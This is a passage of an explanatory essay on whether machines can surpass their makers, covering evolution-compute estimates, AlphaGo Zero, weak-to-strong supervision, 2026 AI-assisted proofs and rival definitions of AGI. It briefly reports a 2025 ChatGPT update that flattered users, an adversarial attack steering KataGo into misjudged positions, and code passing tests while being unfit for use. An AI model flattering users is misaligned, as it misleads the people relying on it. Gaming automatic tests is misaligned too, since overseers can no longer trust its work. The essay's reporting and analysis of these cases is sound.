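| Ahuja and Schmidt | Sunlight, used as efficiently as a human body | at most 2×10⁴⁰ |
| Epoch AI | Training of Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ |
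| Nesov | First stage of training a 2026 frontier model | 1.3×10²⁷ |

Cotra's figure is nearly 80 trillion times Nesov's. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate it would reach 10⁴¹ operations in about 20 years. But the cost of training has also been growing 3.5-fold each year, and would be about 75 billion times higher after 20 years. No economy could pay for such a run, so repeating evolution neuron by neuron is impractical.

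Simulating evolution might take even more computation. Sempere objects that Cotra counted only the animals' neurons, although what neurons do depends on what the animal sees and touches. The simulation would also need a world for the animals to live in, just as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as its own moves. A world as simple as the game Minecraft would add almost nothing to the total, but one as detailed as the real Earth could take far more computation than the neurons.

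### Why engineers can skip most of it

Much of what evolution produced had nothing to do with intelligence. Animals needed cells that could extract energy from food, whereas computers run on electricity. Immune systems and parasites evolved in response to one another for hundreds of millions of years. The same fatal mutations kept occurring, with no record that they had failed before. Selection often worked against intelligence too, because a large brain uses a lot of energy and takes a long time to mature, so an animal likely to die young would benefit little from one.

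Someone running an evolutionary search on a computer could avoid these problems by selecting for intelligence directly, setting gradually harder tests, and changing the procedure if it got stuck. They could probably also use a much simpler world than Earth. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one most like nature, because an artificial one could reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving instead of fast reflexes.

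They could not calculate how much computation this would save, but suggest it might be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. Cotra's estimate is about 10¹⁴ times the computation used in the largest current training runs. A saving of 10⁵ would therefore leave the search far out of reach, while a saving of 10²⁵ would make it easily feasible, so we cannot tell from these estimates whether engineers could evolve a mind with today's computers.

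Computing power alone would not be enough, because a search limited to designs incapable of AGI would fail on even the fastest computer. Lin, in *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin (linkpost)*, objects that nobody knows how to specify a range of designs that includes one capable of AGI and is also small or orderly enough to search efficiently.

Engineers don't have to use an evolutionary search to build AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it, and people did so without using evolution to design aircraft. On this view, evolution shows only that the problem is not extraordinarily hard, and engineers may solve it in their own way. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this argument has some appeal but stress that it assumes engineers are good at finding such solutions,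 which the history of life can't show. The evidence for that has to come from what engineers have built, and machine learning is the most important precedent.

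## Can a trained system surpass its designers and teachers?

Engineers have built machines that outplay them since the 1950s. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers (draughts) program that improved with practice, much as Ashby had predicted a chess machine could. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that after eight to ten hours of play, the program played better than he did.

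The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. Each score was a weighted sum of features that Samuel had listed, such as how many moves a side had available. He didn't know how much each feature mattered, so he had the program find the weights. It compared its score for the current position with the score it got by looking ahead, which was usually more reliable, and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. Samuel fixed only the weight for being ahead in pieces, to give the learning a direction.

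Even so, Samuel agreed with Lovelace. In a 1960 reply to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, he wrote of computers that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He had put in the rules and the features, and the program couldn't invent a feature he had left out. But he hadn't put in the weights that made it a better player than he was, though it never matched the best human players.

### AlphaGo Zero

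In 2017 Google DeepMind went much further with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying any human games. It started with random moves and played only against itself. An earlier version of AlphaGo had studied human games before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Its neural network takes a position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates who will win. During training, the program ran about 1,600 simulations before each move to see where the likely moves led. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 30 per cent, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and spends 75 per cent of the simulations on it. Training then pushes the network's 30 per cent towards 75, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. A better network makes the next search better. The program therefore doesn't need a stronger player to teach it, because looking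 ahead usually leads to a better move than the network's first guess.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. For comparison, DeepMind trained another network on the moves of human experts. That network better predicted professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

People still supplied the rules, the design of the network and the search, and a great deal of specialised hardware. They also supplied a clear win condition. A simple program can identify the winner of every game of Go, so the system could learn from millions of games without anyone judging them.

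A Go program trained by playing against itself learns most about the positions that come up in those games. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source system of this kind. Their program won most of its games against KataGo by steering it into positions it misjudged, even though ordinary amateurs could beat their program. KataGo was better than every human in normal play, but not in every position.

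### How a pupil can beat its teachers

Most human work has no clear measure of success, so developers often train machines to imitate people. A machine that learns from many people can do better than even the best of them if their mistakes differ.

Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With eleven such advisers, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, even though no adviser has learned anything, because the others usually outvote an adviser who makes a mistake.

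Shared errors reduce or remove this gain. If all eleven advisers rely on the same faulty textbook, they make the same mistakes and the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. If they use the textbook for half the questions and think independently about the rest, the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time. Adding more advisers could never raise that above 80 per cent, because they would still share the textbook's mistakes. If independent advisers are each right only 40 per cent of the time, voting makes things worse, since a majority of three is right only 35 per cent of the time.

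In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can benefit in this way. They took about a billion human games from the chess website Lichess and trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received each game only as a string of text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels of difficulty, and lost any game in which it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

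The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 can expect to score about 95 per cent against one rated 1000.

They reached that level only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how a model chooses among the moves it considers likely. Suppose a model has learned that players in some position choose move A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent. At a temperature of 1, it plays the moves in those proportions, like a player picked at random from its training data. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so A rises to about 66 per cent. Close to 0, it nearly always plays A, as if the players it learned from had voted on the move. Zhang and colleagues proved that under their assumptions a model can't outperform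 the best of its teachers at a temperature of 1 but can at a low temperature, for instance if the teachers are each good at different things. Most of the gain in chess came from a small share of positions, probably those in which a weak player is liable to blunder and lose the game.

The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its data. Better players may make fewer of the careless mistakes that others would outvote, so a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes would be shared. A vote also can't produce a good move that hardly anyone in the data would consider. Lichess gives newcomers a rating of 1500, so these models were far weaker than AlphaZero, which had learned from the results of games.

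### Weak supervisors and strong students

A supervisor can also be much less capable than the student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. They used small language models in place of the human supervisors:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, with some mistakes.
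2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the supervisor and the best possible result the student had closed:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent, the student has closed half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor's mistakes would close none of it.

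The tasks included 22 sets of questions about language, common sense and ethics. When a model at the level of GPT-2, from 2019, supervised GPT-4, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap. It closed nearly 80 per cent when the training also rewarded confident predictions, which made it easier for GPT-4 to disagree with a wrong label.

The student could do this because it had already learned a great deal from human text, and the labels mostly showed it which task to do. So the experiment doesn't show that a weak teacher can create a new ability. Burns and colleagues also warn that their results may be too optimistic about future systems. GPT-4's training text contained many examples of people doing these tasks well, but a superhuman system would have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. It might also find its supervisors' errors easier to imitate than GPT-4 found a small model's,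 because it would have seen so much human behaviour.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student model improves on its weaker teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also finds that the teacher has to be reasonably good to begin with, and that a student trained too long on the teacher's labels starts to learn the teacher's mistakes too.

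### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning gives language models the same advantage as AlphaGo Zero when a program can check their answers.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that it had trained this way on mathematics, code and similar problems without first giving it worked examples of reasoning. During training, its accuracy on a difficult American school competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70. It also began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps, which nobody had shown it how to do. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, accuracy rose to about 87 per cent, because the model's wrong answers varied.

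This method needs problems that the model can already solve occasionally. If it has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, eight attempts will include at least one success 57 per cent of the time. If its chance is one in a thousand, that happens less than 1 per cent of the time. When all eight attempts fail, they get the same score, so the training algorithm cannot identify which steps were better. Developers therefore have to find hard problems that the model can sometimes solve, and replace them as it improves.

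Researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or brings out those the model already had. Yang Yue and colleagues gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem and found that those without reinforcement learning solved at least as many problems as those with it. On this evidence, training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. But Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer, on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed to solve in any of its attempts. Problems that no person had solved would be a harder test, because their solutions could not be in the text the models learned from.

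### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics has many such problems, and a proof is unusually easy to check. Mathematicians can write one in Lean, a programming language that makes each step explicit enough for a fairly small program to confirm that it follows from earlier steps.

After leading models reached gold-medal standard in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that this was a good baseline for what to expect of them. Models have since passed that baseline. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions, or partial solutions, to 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, and that 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired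 14 others. The average result took about as much computing power as a ChatGPT Pro subscriber uses in three hours. The model failed on more than 90 per cent of the problems, but mathematicians had failed to solve them too.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It implies that a standard formula for the number of primes below x is off by at most about √x · ln x / (8π) once x is larger than a few thousand. For example, there are about 455 million primes below ten billion, and the formula's error would be at most about 92,000.

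In August 2026 Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an unreleased model's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it improved a known bound on how many of the zeros are where Riemann expected them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October and that human experts worked through the argument. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, 17 million lines long and written in Lean, that he had found with Claude.

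The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, dozens of people compiled the code, and several separate programs checked every step. Two of those programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false step. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, records another check, covering all 175,187 files, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. It found no errors.

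None of these people could have found the proof, and nobody had to understand it to confirm that it was right. This matters for the superior-maker claim because it shows how makers can select for work beyond their own ability. But Alpöge also helped produce the proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that contrasts his months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore best described as joint work by a person and a machine.

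People contributed much less to the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains it with two formulas for square tables of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern with many more products, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for a table with 20 rows. A well-known shortcut finds the determinant of that table in a few thousand steps, but it doesn't work for the permanent, where every product is added. The best known method for the permanent takes roughly twice as many steps with each extra row. VP ≠ VNP implies that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent efficiently.

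Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart on 23 November. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. It also reports that Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thinks the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had. According to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), an internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation.

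These successes are part of a wider pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, only about a fifth of AI results and about a quarter of human results over the past decade were counterexamples (exceptions to a proposed rule), which might take little insight to find. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21 per cent, in OpenAI's release.

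AI systems have proved statements that neither their designers nor any of the people whose writing they learned from had managed to prove. Humanity as a whole might have proved them eventually, but defenders of the superior-maker claim would still have to explain how the machines proved them first.

### Work without a clear test

Besides proving statements, mathematicians decide which questions are worth asking, invent definitions and explain their ideas to one another. Lean can't check whether they do these things well. OpenAI's model worked on problems that people had already posed. Alpöge's proof came without a paper, and he explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has used AI systems to write a guide to the argument for human readers. The draft of 22 November was already 265 pages long and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. In *The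 Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) thinks that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers could do all sorts of new things with them, but he knows of no direct practical use for the results yet.

Training on checkable problems can improve other skills, depending on the training method. In a 2025 study of more than 20 models, Maggie Huan and colleagues found that most models that had improved at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. In a controlled comparison using only mathematical problems, models trained by reinforcement, which learn from results, also improved at other kinds of task, whereas models trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at them. The models trained by reinforcement seem to have learned something about reasoning that was useful beyond mathematics.

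A model can also pass a test and still do poor work. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from real software projects. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests in 38 per cent of attempts. The researchers read a sample of the passing code and judged that none of it was ready to use, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor structure. Later models write much better code, but the example shows that an automatic test can leave out much of a programmer's job.

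Computer security shows a similar pattern. A flaw in a program is fairly easy to confirm, and *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that people reported many more flaws in 2026. Most of the extra reports for two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, credited AI. The increase was generally smaller for more severe flaws, and smaller still for flaws attackers had used. This may be because AI is better at finding flaws than at finding the ones that matter. But serious flaws may also be rarer or harder to find, and attackers may not have had time to use the new ones.

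Where no automatic test exists, developers usually train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the score. The result depends on how well those people judge. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company concluded that it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The training had worked, but people sometimes like an answer for bad reasons. Burns and colleagues' student models also gained least from weak supervision when predicting human preferences, so learning more than the supervisor knows worked worst on the task developers rely on when they have no automatic test.

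Some work has a clear but slow test. A company can find out whether a strategy was good by following it for ten years, and even then it may not know how much was luck. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days, but no one can run a company millions of times. Human managers face the same difficulty, yet some become good at their jobs by learning from a few ambiguous results and applying what they already know about people, money and organisations. Slow feedback therefore doesn't put such work beyond machines, but a machine would have to learn more from each result than AlphaGo Zero did, or bring more knowledge from elsewhere.

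## What would count as general intelligence?

A machine that proves a theorem no mathematician could prove has surpassed its makers at mathematics. Whether it is generally intelligent depends on the definition. Most definitions belong to one of five families, which are based on the paid work a machine can do, how well it performs over a broad range of tasks, how it compares with people on a list of mental abilities, how efficiently it learns, and how well it would do in every environment a computer could simulate. Two older ideas, that an intelligent machine can pass for a person in conversation and that it must inwardly understand what it does, don't fit any of these families.

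### Doing people's paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition has the advantage that employers already judge work. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a test suggested by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is AI, and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann's threshold is passing in half of all jobs, weighted by money.

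The result can depend on whether work is weighted by wages or by number of workers. Suppose an economy has 100 surgeons who earn $400,000 each and 1,000 cleaners who earn $30,000 each. The surgeons earn $40 million of the $70 million in total wages. A machine that could only do surgery would do 57 per cent of the work if weighted by wages, but only 9 per cent if weighted by number of workers.

OpenAI's definition uses the plural "systems", so it is unclear whether one machine has to do all this work. If many machines can share it, the definition includes some that nobody would call generally intelligent. Most people in 1800 worked on the land, so a fleet of self-driving tractors and harvesters could have done most of the valuable work of that time, even if it could do nothing else. The definition also excludes a machine that thinks as well as any person but only gives advice, because such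 a machine is not autonomous.

### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years a great deal of money depended on what OpenAI meant by AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) begins in July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the company's technology.

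The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This is a poor test of intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone has produced billions of dollars in value without being generally intelligent. A company that built a generally intelligent machine might also never make $100 billion from it if rivals sold similar machines cheaply.

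In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. Fletcher and Khan argue that a threshold like this changes both companies' incentives even if the technology stays the same, and may reward delay and vagueness about what the systems can do.

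The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would have a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. OpenAI published new principles at about the same time, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that they emphasised AGI less than the charter did. So when OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, its payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether it had.

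### Levels of performance and breadth

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI that separate how well a system does a task from how many kinds of task it can do. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes the general category as covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the lowest level is "Emerging", and a general system is "Competent" if it performs as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. It is "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The levels also apply to narrow systems, such as AlphaGo, which is a Virtuoso at Go.

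The comparison with *skilled* adults makes this a high standard. Todd defends it in *Do we already have AGI?*, arguing that employers hire specialists, not people picked at random. But hardly anyone is as good as the median lawyer at law, the median nurse at nursing and the median translator at translation. Almost everyone would therefore fall short of Competent AGI, even though Legg's minimum standard for AGI, doing what people can typically do, was meant to include them.

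"Most tasks" is also vague. Suppose a system reaches the 90th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and the 40th on the rest. The system is an Expert if "most" means more than half, but not even Competent if "most" means at least 80. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing, and propose five degrees of it instead.

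In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a more detailed framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

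Burnell and colleagues would test each of the ten faculties with tasks that the system's developers have not seen. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The result for each faculty is the percentage of people the system beats. They present the ten results as a profile because a single score would hide a serious weakness. They expect a system below the human median in any faculty to struggle with some real-world tasks, and one above the median in all ten to do well at many.

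Few people would be above the median in all ten faculties, so a machine could fail this standard and still be as capable as most people. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet the standard. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share would be higher, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, it would be only about one in eleven.

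Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its harness, because that is what people use. They admit that this is a little like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent. They also say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody can draw up a full profile yet.

### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if it at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different mental tests and finding out which scores rise and fall together. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 per cent of the total:

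| Ability | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread takes to bake |
| Reading and writing | Find the length of a warranty in a document |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Discover an unstated rule for sorting cards |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list |
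| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story read yesterday |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and recall facts without inventing any |
| Visual processing | Identify which flat shape will not fold into a cube |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm |
| Speed | Quickly choose the larger of two numbers |

The abilities have weighted parts. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4 per cent, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs 2 per cent each, and planning and adapting to feedback 1 per cent each. A system has to score 100 per cent to count as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure only the mind. They also leave out specialised knowledge that earns money, so a machine could meet their definition and still be unable to do most professional jobs.

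They acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice and that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90 per cent but couldn't store any new long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead combines the scores in ways that penalise imbalance, such as the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. The system with amnesia would then get zero overall, because its score for storing memories is zero.

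The requirement of a perfect score would exclude a brilliant mathematician who has been blind from birth, because she would lose nearly all the marks for visual processing, even though she clearly has general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether a system may wait for someone to prompt it. A machine that never acted on its own initiative might therefore qualify under their definition, although it would fail OpenAI's.

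### Learning efficiently

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He thinks abilities such as reading and writing should not count as intelligence, because people acquire them through experience. A fair comparison has to account for the knowledge the system started with, how much experience it needed and how different the new task was from the old ones.

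Chollet's reason is that developers can increase a program's skill by building in knowledge or giving it more data. He imagines a program that stores a vast number of situations, each with a suitable action, and always takes the action stored for the situation most similar to the present one. With unlimited examples it could master any video game, but those examples wouldn't help it with a different kind of task.

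OpenAI Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. That is about 394 million hours, or 39,000 times as much as a person who has practised for 10,000 hours. Within days of OpenAI Five's public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

ARC Prize, which uses Chollet's puzzles, applies the same idea when it describes AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. To measure this, testers need tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. Otherwise the developers can solve the tasks themselves and build the solutions into the system.

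By this standard, a machine that knew almost nothing could be AGI if it learned as readily as a child, while one that did every human job would not be if it had needed far more practice than people do and would need as much again to learn anything new. Whether a language model qualifies depends partly on how we count its training text. If we count the text as experience, the model has needed vastly more of it than any person, which is Bach's objection to systems that take in the entire internet. If we instead compare the text to what evolution built into the human brain, only what the model learns afterwards should count as experience.

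### Success in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to humans. They treat it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent notices and changes its guess.

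*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives their measure in full:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ(π).

Here π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action from everything that has happened so far, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. The symbol μ stands for one environment and E for the set of all environments a computer could simulate. V_μ(π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sign Σ means we add up the results for every environment in E.

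Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits about one in a million. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. An agent with expected rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0 would score about 0.119. An agent with expected rewards of 0.5, 0.9 and 1 would score only about 0.092, because its advantage is in the more complex environments.

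Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. They imagine a man who points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?". Anyone who answers "yes" gets the note. After twelve rounds a sensible player has learned to say "yes", but in the thirteenth round the man shoots anyone who does. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive by saying "no". But the sensible player does better on average across many environments when the simpler ones count more.

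Nobody can calculate the score. To find K(μ), we would have to check whether each shorter program describes the same environment. Some of those programs never finish, and no general method can identify all the ones that don't. The sum also has infinitely many terms. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) notes that the weights depend on which universal computer we use to measure complexity, and that this choice is far from trivial. The agent with the highest possible score, Hutter's AIXI, is also impossible to compute. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the measure as a theoretical definition that we cannot use directly to evaluate real agents.

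The measure also gives very little weight to the world people live in. Even if the shortest program that describes that world had only 1,000 bits, surely far too few, perfect success in it would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, to an agent's score. A machine that had mastered every human profession could therefore rank below one that was slightly better at very simple guessing games.

### One machine under all five definitions

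A hypothetical machine answers questions in every profession as well as the top tenth of practitioners do. It works through a computer and has no body. A day after learning something, it retains only a tenth of what it learned.

Suppose jobs requiring a body make up 40 per cent of paid work by value, and jobs requiring a good memory for clients and projects make up another 25 per cent. The machine could then do the remaining 35 per cent, so it would fail OpenAI's definition. If we counted only work that doesn't require a body, it could do 58 per cent (35 out of 60) and might pass. The charter makes no exception for physical work, but people often discuss AGI as if it did.

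The machine's lack of a body doesn't matter under Google DeepMind's levels. The machine could count as Expert if its memory hurt its performance on only a minority of tasks, unless we treat learning new skills as essential. Under the 2026 framework, it would fall below the human median in memory and probably in learning, so its profile would show a serious weakness regardless of how broad its knowledge was.

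An AI system with full marks for nine abilities and one mark out of ten for long-term memory storage would score 91 per cent in total, which is not AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. The geometric mean of the same scores is 79 per cent, and the harmonic mean, which penalises imbalance even more, is 53 per cent.

Its developers could add software that saves notes and shows them to the machine the next day. Burnell and colleagues would test the machine together with its built-in tools, so good notes could improve its profile. Hendrycks and colleagues are warier of such workarounds because they think relying on very long inputs in place of long-term memory is expensive and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context.

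Under Chollet's definition, the machine's expert knowledge does not count towards its intelligence. Suppose it learns an unfamiliar game in five hours, while a person needs ten. On the first day it is the more efficient learner. But if it has to relearn the game every day, after 30 days it will have spent 150 hours learning it, while the person will still have spent only ten.

Legg and Hutter's measure has no pass mark, and nobody could work out the machine's score. Having no body would not lower the score, since the environments consist only of exchanged symbols. Poor memory would reduce the machine's reward wherever early lessons matter later, as with the biased coins. Its knowledge of law and medicine would add almost nothing to its score.

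### Is any intelligence general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject AGI as a goal because they think even humans are not general. They argue that evolution adapted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we don't notice how bad we are at others. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is great at chess only by comparison with other people, and an ordinary computer can easily beat him.

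Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a human brain, with enough time, memory and data, could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but "general" need not mean unlimited. People can still learn a far wider range of tasks than a chess program can, and Goertzel conceded from the start that no real intelligence is totally general.

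Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do useful things that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it adapts to new tasks. Somebody would still have to decide which tasks are important. The goal is also much more demanding than AGI, since a machine equal to humans in every respect would not meet it.

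They also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem is equally likely. For example, of all possible sequences of coin tosses that begin with three heads, half continue with heads and half with tails. If every sequence is equally likely, no method of predicting the next toss can be right more than half the time on average.

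Chollet had used the theorem in a 2017 essay to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) that the real world is much more orderly than the average over all possible worlds. For example, in our world a coin that has landed heads a million times is more likely to land heads again than tails.

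He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule starts from the assumption that the coin has some fixed bias and that every bias is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

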